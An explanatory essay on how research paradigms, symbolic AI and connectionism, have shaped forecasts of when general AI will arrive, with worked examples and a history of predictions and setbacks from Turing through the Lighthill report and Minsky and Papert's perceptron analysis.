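# How Research Paradigms Have Shaped Forecasts of When General AI Will Arrive

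## What a timeline forecast is and how a research paradigm enters it

A timeline forecast is a date, range of dates or probability distribution for when machines will reach a defined level of ability. Since 1950, computer scientists, philosophers and journalists have made such forecasts about general, human-level artificial intelligence, and their dates have differed by decades. They disagree partly because they trust different research paradigms, which are shared views of what intelligence consists of, which methods can produce it and what counts as progress. Somebody who thinks present methods need only more computing power will give an earlier date than somebody who thinks a basic idea is still missing, even if both have read the same results.

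### Forms and targets

The simplest forecast is a single date. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) quotes the inventor Ray Kurzweil's prediction that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be taken for a person in written conversation. Other forecasters give a range, such as 2030 to 2040. A fuller forecast attaches probabilities to years. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023 and collected three pairs of year and probability from each person for each milestone. Half of the respondents gave probabilities for fixed years, and the other half gave years for fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%). The survey team then fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

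For the survey's main question, the average probability curve reached 10% in 2027 and 50% in 2047. Quoting only 2047 omits the 10% chance of arrival by 2027. Comparisons across decades also lose this information, because most old forecasts are single dates. Armstrong put forecasts on one scale by taking the midpoint of any range, the 50% year of any distribution and the median expert's forecast in any group.

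The target varies as much as the form. Three terms recur:

- **Human-level AI** is the oldest and loosest. Armstrong and Sotala use it for a machine whose cognitive performance is comparable to a person's, without listing the tasks.
- **AGI**, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI able to do most intellectual work at human level. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, define it as the ability to perform most economically valuable work at or above human level across many domains.
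- **HLMI**, high-level machine intelligence, is the survey term. Under Grace and colleagues' definition it arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They told respondents to consider whether this is feasible and to ignore whether anyone adopts it.

A system that did nine-tenths of office work could be AGI under the definition from Sarma and colleagues at RAND, a policy research organisation, which uses the word "most". It would fall well short of HLMI, whose definition uses "every". Even small changes of wording affect forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked a separate group of respondents about "full automation of labor", when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. The 50% year was 2116, 69 years later than for HLMI. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two events should lie close together, and the survey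 team could not explain the gap.

Forecasters may also have different stages in mind. Sarma and colleagues distinguish when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from when it is widely deployed and when it measurably affects the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no large effect on employment before 2045 could both be right.

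### Two paradigms and one handwritten digit

Symbolic AI builds intelligence from explicit symbols, rules and search that people write. Two of its founders, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, held that intelligent activity requires a physical symbol system, a machine that stores symbols and manipulates them by rule (Zhang, 2022, *A Historical Interaction between Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy*). To make a program recognise handwritten digits this way, a programmer first writes code that thins the ink to lines and lists the loops, loose ends and corners. The programmer then writes a rule for each digit. One loop with no loose ends is a 0, and two loops, one above the other, make an 8. A loop with a tail rising from it is a 6. A horizontal stroke that turns downward at its right end is a 7. Anyone can inspect the rules and see why the program gave its answer. But the rules fail on some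 real handwriting, because a hurried 0 may not close and some people put a bar through the 7. A person has to notice each kind of failure and write another rule to handle it.

Connectionism builds intelligence from networks of simple units and learns the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. Here the image enters as a grid of numbers, say 28 by 28, that give the darkness of each pixel. Each unit multiplies its inputs by their weights, adds the products and passes the sum through a simple function to the next layer. The last layer has ten units, one per digit, and the unit with the highest value gives the answer. The weights start at random, so the first answers are no better than guesses. A training algorithm compares the output for each labelled image with the correct output and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After many thousands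 of images the network reads digits well, although nobody has programmed in a description of a 7 and nobody can easily extract one from the weights. Deep learning, the basis of today's language models, is connectionism with many-layered networks and large data sets.

Suppose somebody asks both builders when their programs will be able to read anyone's handwriting. The symbolic programmer tries to count the rules still missing. The connectionist plots the error rate against the number of training images and extends the line.

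### Where a paradigm enters a forecast

Like the two builders, forecasters of AGI disagree about what work remains. Sarma and colleagues match their views to dates. Those who think that scaling (larger models, more data and more computation, with the basic method unchanged) with incremental improvements will be enough expect AGI between the late 2020s and the early 2030s. Those who think that deep learning needs targeted new designs expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2040s. Those who think that deep learning has fundamental limits expect it in the 2050s or later. RAND's researchers drew up these groups as ideal types from the literature, in a text that language models largely drafted and people checked. The groups show how a date follows from a view of the remaining work, but they do not measure how many experts hold each view.

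A paradigm also determines which quantity a forecaster tracks as progress. A symbolic researcher could count the facts and rules in a knowledge base, but a connectionist would have no use for that number and would track training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) or prediction error. The choice is less obvious than the current attention to compute suggests. Grace and colleagues asked researchers how much slower AI would have advanced over the previous decade if each of five inputs, taken separately, had been halved. Respondents thought a smaller fall in the cost of computation would have slowed progress most, and less researcher effort or algorithmic progress least, but their estimates for the five inputs were fairly similar. So many people answered exactly 0% or 100% that the survey team suspected some had misread the question.

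What counts as the arrival of general AI depends on what a forecaster takes intelligence to be. Under an economic definition, a system qualifies if it can do the work, regardless of how. Sarma and colleagues contrast this with a definition by the AI researcher Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, who divide human cognition into ten domains and score systems on each. The language model GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% on that scale. GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57% and was severely weak in long-term memory. Someone who regards memory as part of intelligence would see that weakness as a gap still to be closed, but it may not matter to an employer who can supply the missing memory from a database.

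Finally, a survey's results depend on whom it asks. Grace and colleagues wrote to people who had recently published in six leading AI venues. This rule is reasonable, but it favours whichever paradigm fills those venues at the time. In the 1960s, when symbolic work dominated the field, the same rule would have found mostly symbolic researchers. Place of work also seems to matter. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found the academics more sceptical of explosive growth than the staff of leading AI companies. Twenty-five interviews cannot show whether the academics know something different or whether doubters avoid such companies. The same caution applies to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. TechSpot reported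 that 76% of the 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and The Decoder reported that 67% of the respondents were academics.

### Accumulation and insight

Armstrong and Sotala divide the work that might remain into "grind" and "insight". Grind, called accumulation here, is more of a known input (labour, money, data or computation). Insight is a new idea that nobody yet has. People predict fairly well how long accumulation will take. Even for video games, which need a lot of creative work, studios' release dates are often optimistic but seldom absurd. Nobody offers a comparable date for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since the nineteenth century. AI's arrival may be even harder to predict, because mathematicians at least know exactly which statement they have to prove.

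To extrapolate a date for general AI, forecasters need a measurable quantity, a record of its past growth and the level of it that general AI would require. Computation supplies the first two. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study of progress beyond AGI, estimates that each year computation per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on hardware grows 2.5 times, and better algorithms cut the computation needed for the same result to a third. Multiplying these gains gives 11.25, which the researchers round down to tenfold yearly growth in effective compute. Forecasters can't extrapolate the arrival of a missing idea this way, because an idea has no units or growth rate. Genewein and colleagues write that scaling is the only route to more capable AI, among those they examine, for which forecasters can fit a model to past data. They call true paradigm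 shifts nearly impossible to predict.

Armstrong and Sotala object to a common argument that AI will arrive once computers match some property of the brain, such as its operations per second. The argument treats progress toward AI as pure accumulation, so it holds only if its author shows that no new insight is necessary, which they found was often not done. They make an exception for whole brain emulation, a plan to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer, because its advocates do argue that the remaining work is accumulation.

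Important abilities may jump even when the overall trend is smooth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding large numbers. Language models' performance at this rose sharply once users prompted them to work step by step, rather than improving gradually as the models grew. The timing of a single large idea is hard to forecast, but many small ideas together can produce a steady trend. Genewein and colleagues attribute the steady gains in algorithmic efficiency mostly to many incremental changes, with few breakthroughs among them.

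A forecaster can still assign probabilities to such an idea, but not by extending a trend. Sarma and colleagues describe one method, by the researcher Tom Davidson, which builds on Laplace's rule of succession. In its simplest form, the rule says that if all n attempts so far have failed, the next has a 1/(n+2) chance of success. If each year since 1956, when the field took its name, counts as one failed attempt, then n is 70. The chance of success is then about 1.4% within the next year, 12% within ten years and 50% within 71 years. Davidson's own version adjusts the starting probability and the definition of an attempt, and the answer depends heavily on both.

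### Combining the two in one forecast

Most forecasters are unsure whether accumulation will be enough. Their forecast is then a weighted average of two others:

P(arrival by t) = p·F1(t) + (1−p)·F2(t)

Here p is the forecaster's degree of belief that the current approach suffices. F1(t) is the probability of arrival by time t if it does, and trends in computation or performance can inform this estimate. F2(t) is the probability of arrival by time t if it does not, and it has to account for the time needed to find and develop a new approach.

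An invented example shows how much p can matter. Suppose that two forecasters agree on both distributions and differ only in p. The median waiting time is 5 years if the current approach suffices and 30 years if it does not. Both waiting times are exponential, so the chance of arrival in the coming year, given no arrival so far, never changes. For a median of m years, this gives F(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m). The probability of arrival within ten years is therefore 75% under F1 and about 21% under F2.

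| Invented example | p = 0.8 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of arrival within 10 years | about 64% | about 32% |
| Time until the chance reaches 50% | about 6 years | about 21 years |
| Time until the chance reaches 90% | about 33 years | about 90 years |

These two forecasters would accept all of each other's graphs, yet their median dates would still be about fifteen years apart. Better trend data would not bring their dates closer unless it also helped show whether the current approach is sufficient. The 90% row shows that the forecaster with p = 0.8, who expects arrival in about six years, still has to allow for a wait of three decades, which a single date would conceal.

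The effect of p depends on the gap between F1 and F2. In the example, the gap at ten years is about 54 percentage points, so increasing p by 0.1 raises the ten-year probability by about 5 points. If a forecaster thought researchers would replace a failed approach within a year or two, F1 and F2 would be nearly equal and p would have little effect.

The probability p is also undefined until the forecaster says what counts as the current approach. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that today's recipe of training, fine-tuning and extra computation at the time of use will not reach human-level AGI as it stands. But they class several of the missing pieces, including the ability to keep learning after training, as evolutions of the current paradigm, and reserve "paradigm shift" for changes such as completely new architectures. A researcher who expects continual learning to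 be added to existing networks could therefore report a p of 0.8 or 0.2, depending on whether they count that addition as part of the current approach, without changing the forecast date.

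## The first forecasts, 1950 to 1965

### Turing's estimate

In 1950 there was no established approach to machine intelligence, and the few digital computers in operation mostly did calculations. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, called the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with an imitation game, the original Turing test, in which an interrogator tries to tell a machine from a person through typed messages. Turing believed that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes, compared with 50% from guessing. The machine would therefore have to cause a mistake in at least three games out of ten, which is much easier than reaching HLMI. Turing also hoped that machines would eventually compete with people in all purely intellectual fields, but gave no date for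 that.

Turing started by estimating how much memory a machine would need. He cited estimates that the brain stores between 10^10 and 10^15 binary digits, favoured the low end, and supposed that most of this capacity holds visual impressions. He therefore expected 10^9 digits to be enough for the imitation game, about half of what he thought the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* contained. The computer at Manchester, where he worked, held about 165,000, so a machine that could play the game would need some 6,000 times as much memory. Turing considered 10^7 digits practicable with existing techniques, so engineers had half a century to increase capacity another hundredfold. He thought computers were probably fast enough already, because their parts worked about a thousand times faster than nerve cells.

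Programming was the main problem. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and he calculated that about sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they threw nothing away:

60 people × 50 years × 365 days × 1,000 digits ≈ 1.1 × 10^9 digits

Turing's arithmetic is right if the programmers work every day of the year and the program fills the machine's entire memory. With 250 working days a year, the job needs 80 people. The calculation does not support the date, because Turing assumed fifty years and worked out how many people the job would take. By the same reasoning, 600 people could have finished in five years. Turing admitted that he had no very convincing positive arguments and presented his forecast as a conjecture.

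Turing also wanted a quicker method, and suggested programming a child's mind and then educating it. The experimenter would build a simple machine, teach it, see how well it learned, alter it and try again. Turing compared this to evolution but expected it to go faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a remedy. A reward would make the behaviour just before it more likely to recur, and a punishment would make it less likely. These signals carry little information, so the teacher would also need a language for giving orders. Turing had taught one such machine a few things, but his method was too unorthodox for him to count the experiment as a success.

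Turing left open how much to build into the child machine. It could be as simple as possible, or it could start with a complete system of logical inference. The first option resembles later connectionism and the second resembles symbolic AI, but he did not forecast separate dates for them.

The founders of the field did not separate work on neural networks from other approaches to AI either. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked for support for ten people to work for two months. They conjectured that people could describe every feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Their topics included networks of artificial neurons as well as language and abstraction, and Minsky had already built a machine that simulated learning in nerve nets. Like Turing, they thought the main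 obstacle was writing the programs rather than computers' capacity. They expected a significant advance on at least one problem in a single summer, but gave no date for human-level AI. In *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) judge the proposal wildly inaccurate, yet think it would have looked like the most reliable estimate available at the time.

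### Two programs that reasoned

Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote the Logic Theorist in 1955 and 1956. It looked for proofs of theorems from *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program started with the statement to prove and worked back towards axioms and theorems it already had. It used three main methods:

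1. **Substitution.** The program looks for a known theorem that turns into the target when it replaces the variables or rewrites a term by its definition. If it finds one, the proof is complete.
2. **Detachment.** To prove B, the program looks for a known theorem of the form "A implies B" and makes A the new problem.
3. **Chaining.** To prove "A implies C", the program looks for a known theorem "A implies B" and makes "B implies C" the new problem. It can also work from the other end.

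The program can prove the theorem "if p implies not-p, then not-p" by substitution alone. It starts with the axiom "(A or A) implies A" and replaces A with not-p, which gives "(not-p or not-p) implies not-p". Whitehead and Russell define "p implies q" as "not-p or q", so the program can rewrite "not-p or not-p" as "p implies not-p", which gives the theorem.

Harder theorems produce new problems, which produce more. If each one led to ten others, a program that checked every chain of six steps would have a million to examine. The Logic Theorist therefore used heuristics, rules of thumb that save work but may miss a solution. For example, it focused on known theorems whose structure resembled the target's. According to an online history, *The Program That Proved Theorems Before AI Had a Name*, the program proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in the book. But even with heuristics, its searches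 soon became far too slow beyond simple theorems, according to Wolfram Science's *Automated theorem proving*.

The same three men designed their next program, the General Problem Solver, for more than one kind of problem. It used means-ends analysis, which compares the present situation with the goal, picks a difference and looks in a table for an operation that reduces it. Suppose the program has to turn "R and (if not-P then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R":

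1. R is on the wrong side. The table links this difference to an operation that swaps the two sides, which gives "(if not-P then Q) and R".
2. The bracket contains "if ... then" where the goal has "or". Another operation rewrites "if A then B" as "not-A or B", which gives "(P or Q) and R".
3. P and Q are in the wrong order. Swapping them gives "(Q or P) and R", which is the goal.

If an operation does not fit the present expression, the program sets a new goal of changing the expression until the operation fits, and applies the same procedure to that goal. Nothing in the procedure is specific to logic, so the program looked like a step toward general intelligence. But a person still had to describe each new problem in symbols and supply the operations and the table. The National Academy of Sciences' *Allen Newell* (2024) recounts that Newell spent much of his later career on the inflexibility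 and other limitations that kept these early programs from becoming a general theory of mind.

### The ten-year predictions

A program that proves theorems in logic is evidence about general intelligence only if other thinking works the same way. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958), in *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, held that it largely does. They expected a person to solve mathematical problems and choose chess moves by similar procedures. Many early researchers went further, believing that chess contained the core of human intellectual behaviour. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early forecasts for the funder Open Philanthropy, quotes Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck's later account of this belief, in which they remark that nobody considered the brilliant chess players who were otherwise unexceptional.

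At a banquet of operations researchers in Pittsburgh on 14 November 1957, Simon announced four predictions, each with a ten-year deadline. He and Newell wrote the address together, and it appeared as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958).

| Prediction for 1967 | What happened |
|---|---|
| A computer will be world chess champion, unless the rules bar it | In 1967 the program Mac Hack played like an amateur. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. |
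| A computer will discover and prove an important new theorem | No program did this by 1967. In 1996 the program EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which had been open since the 1930s, but people had posed the problem. |
| A computer will write music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | Computers were already composing in 1957, but critics did not generally accept the results by 1967. David Cope's programs later won admirers. |
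| Most theories in psychology will be computer programs or qualitative statements about programs | Psychologists increasingly described thought as information processing, but most of their theories did not take this form by 1967. |

The predictions about chess and mathematics clearly failed. The other two are harder to judge because Simon and Newell did not say which critics counted or how closely a theory had to resemble a program.

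Simon told his audience that there were still very few successful programs. In the extracts reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), he gives most attention to the Logic Theorist, but also mentions a program that learned to tell the letter O from the letter A, a computer that designed small electric motors, a fairly good draughts player and several machines that could play chess at a basic level. The General Problem Solver contributed little to the case because its designers did not publish their report on it until 1959. Simon and Newell based their ten-year forecast on these examples and on the speed of recent research, and did not calculate how much work remained. They also expected machines to handle the full range of human problems, but only "in a visible future".

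Some listeners and readers objected early. A chess expert quoted in Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* had read about the team's chess program and thought the first prediction was based on it. He laughed because he knew too much about chess. Gigerenzer and Goldstein recount in a chapter on Simon that the mathematician Richard Bellman called it irresponsible to say that machines think, learn and create without defining those words.

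In 1960 Simon wrote that machines would be capable within twenty years "of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often cite this as a forecast of human-level AI by 1980, but Muehlhauser doubts that Simon meant this. In the same passage, Simon expected people and machines to divide work by comparative advantage, each doing what it is relatively best at. He expected people to keep some manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving, and services that depend on meeting face to face.

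This context rules out a forecast that people would have no jobs by 1980, but it doesn't change Simon's claim about what machines would be able to do. Comparative advantage can leave work for people even when machines can do all of it, because the machines may be more valuable doing other work. Simon's sentence therefore covers the "every task" part of the HLMI definition, but he did not say that machines would do every task better and more cheaply.

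### The perceptron and its publicity

Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, developed the perceptron, a connectionist system that learned from examples to sort patterns into classes. Its sensors were linked to a layer of units by fixed, mostly random connections, and those units were linked to an output unit by connections with adjustable weights. The output unit produced 1 if the weighted sum of its inputs was above zero and 0 otherwise.

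In modern notation, the best-known learning rule changes each weight like this:

new weight = old weight + rate × (correct answer − given answer) × input

Suppose the inputs are 1, 0 and 1, the weights are 0.2, 0.5 and −0.6, and the correct answer is 1. The sum is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4, so the perceptron wrongly answers 0. With a learning rate of 0.3, the rule adds 0.3 to the first and third weights. The second stays the same because its input was 0. The weights are now 0.5, 0.5 and −0.3, the sum is 0.2, and the perceptron answers 1. When an answer is right, the difference in the formula is zero, so the weights don't change. If some set of weights sorts all the training examples correctly, the rule will find one after a finite number of corrections. For some problems no such weights exist, and this limitation later became central to the case against perceptrons.

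The Navy, which paid for the work, presented it to the press in July 1958. In the demonstration, an IBM 704 computer simulating a perceptron learned, after about fifty trials, to tell cards marked on the left from cards marked on the right. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected the machine to develop into one that could walk, talk, see, write, make copies of itself and be aware of its own existence. It also reported that the Navy planned to take about a year and $100,000 to finish a first perceptron that could read and write. The article also included a prediction, with no named source, that later perceptrons would recognise people and translate speech instantly.

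According to the same article, Rosenblatt said that the perceptron would be the first device to think as the human brain does and that perceptrons might explore other planets. He also thought it possible in principle to build conscious brains that reproduced themselves on an assembly line, but he gave no date for this. The only deadline in the article was for the first machine. By 1960 his group had built the Mark I Perceptron, which learned to classify simple shapes and letters but could not read or write in the ordinary sense. In his 1962 book *Principles of Neurodynamics*, Rosenblatt complained about the newspapers' handling of the announcement and described perceptrons as models for studying the brain.

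### Good, Minsky and more cautious colleagues

Muehlhauser traced how the mathematician I. J. Good's forecasts changed. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1.5, which puts it between 1972 and 1989, with 1979 in the middle. The guess applied only if the work succeeded within a century, which he thought more likely than not. Once such a machine could design a better one, he expected an "explosion" in which machines took over all problems of science and technology. In 1962 he put this explosion in 1978, at a cost of $10^(8.7 ± 1.0), or roughly $50 million to $5 billion. In 1965 he thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine, one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, would arrive before 2001. By 1970 he expected it around 1994, give or take ten years.

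These targets differ, so the dates are not directly comparable. Still, in the eight years from 1962 to 1970, Good's central date moved sixteen years later. His 1962 argument was an early case for scaling. He thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, which required a new insight. After that, more money would buy a machine with the potential of a human baby, and a little more would buy a baby Newton.

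Minsky's statements were looser. *Steps Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Minsky, 1961) divided the subject into search, pattern recognition, learning, planning and induction, and acknowledged that there was no generally accepted theory of intelligence. In the same year, when he was 33, Minsky wrote that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within our lifetime. In 1967 he no longer used "may" and was convinced that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation, which means by the 1990s if a generation is 25 to 30 years. Both statements are more cautious than a forecast of three to eight years that a magazine attributed to him in 1970 and that he denied making.

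Like Turing, Minsky thought existing hardware might be enough. At a panel discussion in 1961, he said it was still possible that an IBM 704 with more memory could be as intelligent as a person in fairly broad areas, though he doubted it. John Pierce, who directed research at Bell Labs, asked how long they would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory and a co-author of the Dartmouth proposal, spoke at the same discussion. He accepted that a computer with enough memory could in principle imitate a brain if somebody could describe the brain exactly, which nobody could. He suspected that pattern recognition and translation needed a different type of computer, in which many components together performed each function. He thought engineers would probably have small enough components within a decade, but that the design might be very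 hard to invent.

In 1963 Shannon compared heuristic programming, the method of Newell and Simon, with simulated nerve nets. He thought heuristic programming was in its infancy and would advance remarkably in the next ten or twenty years. He saw a long-range future for nerve nets, but expected nothing spectacular within a decade or two without a breakthrough in neurophysiology. The largest simulations had a few thousand neurons, while he put the number in the brain at ten billion, and he added that nobody would know how to connect that many. He thought machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

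The psychologist J. C. R. Licklider was also cautious, and proposed that people and computers work as partners in the meantime. *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960) cited an Air Force study group's estimate that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone before 1980. That left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, but Licklider added that the fifteen might be ten or 500. Counting from 1960, the partnership could end anywhere from 1975 to 2465.

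### Similar dates from different approaches

Among the dated forecasts, approach made less difference than one might expect.

| Forecast | Expected route | Target | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | A very large program or an educated child machine | Misleading an interrogator in 30% of games | About 2000 |
| Simon, 1960 | Heuristic programs | Any work a man can do | 1980 |
| Good, 1962 | A brain-like machine, enlarged at greater expense | An explosion of machine-led science | 1978 |
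| Minsky, 1967 | Heuristic programs and learning | AI substantially solved | Within a generation |

Simon's and Good's forecasts fell within two years of each other, but their reasoning differed. Simon had programs that solved problems and believed that the same processes underlay most thinking, so he thought the remaining work was to write more programs. Good had no such program and relied on the comparison between animal brains and on money. In 1965 he expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a very large artificial neural network. This suggests that the two sides were optimistic for different reasons, but the evidence is only one forecast from each. Good was also a theorist who did not build networks, and Rosenblatt, who did, gave no date for general intelligence.

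Shannon's forecasts are the best evidence that research approach affected expectations. He assessed heuristic programs and nerve nets at the same time and expected much faster progress from heuristic programs. But he was comparing likely results over the next decade or two, and he did not expect either method to produce human-level machines soon.

The record may also exaggerate how optimistic the field was. Muehlhauser found that the vast majority of early publications do not mention how soon human-level AI might arrive, and he suggests that sceptical researchers had less reason to write about it. Only five of the 65 individual forecasts in the collection he examined came from the earliest AI scientists before 1971.

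## Why estimates lengthened, 1965 to 1980

When Simon's 1967 deadline arrived, researchers were finding that programs that solved small problems usually failed on larger ones. The histories Muehlhauser read agree that by the early to mid-1970s most AI researchers had begun to see how hard human-level AI would be. Symbolic AI and connectionism ran into different obstacles.

### The combinatorial explosion

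A program like the Logic Theorist, with b options at each step, may have to examine b^d sequences to find a solution d steps long. Suppose that a computer checks a million sequences a second, which is generous for the 1960s:

| Length of solution | 10 options per step | 3 options per step |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 2.8 hours | 0.06 seconds |
| 20 steps | 3.2 million years | 58 minutes |
| 30 steps | 32 million billion years | 6.5 years |

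A heuristic that rules out seven options in ten cuts the 20-step search from millions of years to under an hour, but adding ten more steps makes it take years again. A computer a thousand times as fast could search only three more steps in the same time with ten options each, or about six more with three options. Researchers called this growth in the number of possibilities the combinatorial explosion. Because of it, a program's success on short problems was weak evidence that it would soon solve long ones.

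In the early 1970s theorists identified a large class of problems, called NP-complete, for which nobody knows a method that is fast in the hardest cases. A fast method for one of them would yield a fast method for all. The historian Thomas Haigh recounts in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that AI researchers kept meeting problems at least this hard in planning, game playing, learning and reasoning, which dashed hopes of an ingenious breakthrough. The theory did not rule out programs that do well on ordinary cases, and people can't solve the hardest cases quickly either.

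### Machine translation and the ALPAC report

Early translation programs looked words up in a dictionary and rearranged them using grammar rules. They often failed because they lacked knowledge about the world. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had worked on machine translation, gave the example "The box was in the pen." A reader knows that this pen is a child's playpen, because a toy box does not fit inside a writing pen. A program would need to know the usual sizes of boxes and both kinds of pen, and the next sentence might depend on a quite different fact. In 1963 Shannon called the results of machine translation mediocre. He thought first-rate translation would need at least a primitive notion of meaning, which might take some time and significant innovation.

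In 1966 the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), a scientific panel sponsored by the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation and the CIA, found that no machine had translated general scientific text and that none was likely to do so soon. The US government then stopped funding machine translation projects. ALPAC assessed only the near-term prospects for translation and gave no date for human-level AI. But researchers had originally considered translation part of the effort to build intelligent machines, and a decade of work on it had fallen well short of expectations.

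### Dreyfus's critique

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, wrote *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* for RAND in 1965. He pointed out that work on games, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition had followed the same course, with quick success on simple tasks and then much slower progress. In his view, treating the early success as progress toward human intelligence was like treating a climb up a tree as progress toward the moon. He argued that people rely on four abilities that the programs lacked:

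- A good chess player notices a promising part of the board without checking the alternatives one by one.
- People see which features of a problem matter before they start work on it. With the General Problem Solver, a programmer had already decided this by choosing the symbols and operations.
- People use context to understand an ambiguous sentence, and don't need to make every word precise first.
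- People recognise a face or a letter as a whole, without going through a list of its features.

Dreyfus doubted that explicit rules could reproduce these abilities. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he argued that a program with a rule for deciding what is relevant needs another rule for when to apply the first, and so on without end.

According to Muehlhauser, AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus, and those who did often misrepresented what he had written. When the program Mac Hack beat Dreyfus at chess in 1967, some researchers treated the game as a rebuttal, although it had no bearing on his points about language or relevance. Historians still disagree about Dreyfus, and some describe him as badly misinformed. Muehlhauser expected to agree with them, but after reading the 1965 report he judged its criticisms largely correct, for roughly the right reasons. Armstrong and colleagues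 call Dreyfus's work very prescient and think it could have improved AI research if he had not antagonised the researchers.

Chess was Dreyfus's weakest example. By 1975 successful chess programs examined about a million positions per move, as Newell (1982) records in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion with a much larger search. Dreyfus's points about ambiguity and recognition have lasted better, because programs became good at both by learning from examples rather than by following hand-written rules. But those programs run on digital computers, and Dreyfus often wrote that digital computers could not do such things. Muehlhauser reads this as loose wording for computers programmed by symbolic methods. Dreyfus's argument gave readers a reason to reject Simon's date of 1980 but did not provide another date.

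### The Lighthill report

In 1973 the applied mathematician James Lighthill reviewed AI for Britain's Science Research Council. He supported automating industrial tasks and using computers to study the brain, but opposed funding ambitious attempts to unite the two in a general science of machine intelligence. He blamed many of the disappointments of that work on the combinatorial explosion. According to one history that Muehlhauser quotes, the British government then ended support for AI at all but two universities.

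Haigh writes in Communications of the ACM that the council commissioned the report specifically to justify withdrawing money from Donald Michie's laboratory at Edinburgh, the most important AI centre in the country. This is a reason to doubt that Lighthill's verdict was neutral, but it does not change the arithmetic of search. Haigh also cites the historian Jon Agar's view that AI researchers were vulnerable because they had presented narrow achievements as steps toward general intelligence, a connection Lighthill attacked.

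### What a perceptron cannot compute

Connectionists faced a limitation that can be proved in a few lines. Exclusive-or is a function that equals 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Take a single unit with weights w1 and w2 that outputs 1 only if the weighted sum of its inputs is above a threshold θ. To compute exclusive-or, it has to meet four conditions:

- Inputs 0 and 0 must give 0, so 0 ≤ θ.
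- Inputs 1 and 0 must give 1, so w1 > θ.
- Inputs 0 and 1 must give 1, so w2 > θ.
- Inputs 1 and 1 must give 0, so w1 + w2 ≤ θ.

Adding the two middle conditions gives w1 + w2 > 2θ. Since θ is not negative, 2θ is at least θ, so w1 + w2 > θ. This contradicts the last condition, so no such weights exist.

Adding one unit between the inputs and the output solves the problem. Suppose this unit switches on only when both inputs are 1, and its connection to the output has a weight of −2. If the direct connections have weights of 1 and the output's threshold is 0.5, inputs 1 and 1 produce a sum of 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the output is 0 as required. The other three cases also give the correct output.

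*Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) shows that connectionists knew in the early 1960s that extra layers could solve such problems, but had no effective way to train them. The perceptron learning rule compares a unit's answer with the correct one, and nobody knew how to determine the correct answer for a unit in the middle of the network. Rosenblatt included training the earlier layers in a list of open problems he published in 1962. He was most pessimistic about separating a figure from its background and recognising abstract relations.

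Minsky and the mathematician Seymour Papert examined these limits in *Perceptrons* (1969). Rosenblatt's machine had a layer of units with fixed connections in front of its adjustable weights, so the proof above does not settle what it could do. Minsky and Papert asked how many points of an image each fixed unit would need to connect to. At least one unit must connect to every point to tell whether the number of dark points is odd, a task that extends exclusive-or to many inputs. Telling whether a figure is in one piece requires connections to more points as the image grows, and a 100 by 100 grid requires many hundreds for a single unit. The perceptron was supposed to work by combining small pieces of local information, and it could not do either task that way.

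Minsky and Papert also considered units that each see only a small area. In one example, a long figure is in two pieces, and its ends are so far apart that no unit sees both. A change at either end alone joins the pieces, but making both changes leaves two pieces again. If each change alone raises the perceptron's sum above the threshold, both together raise it further, so the perceptron wrongly classifies the figure as connected.

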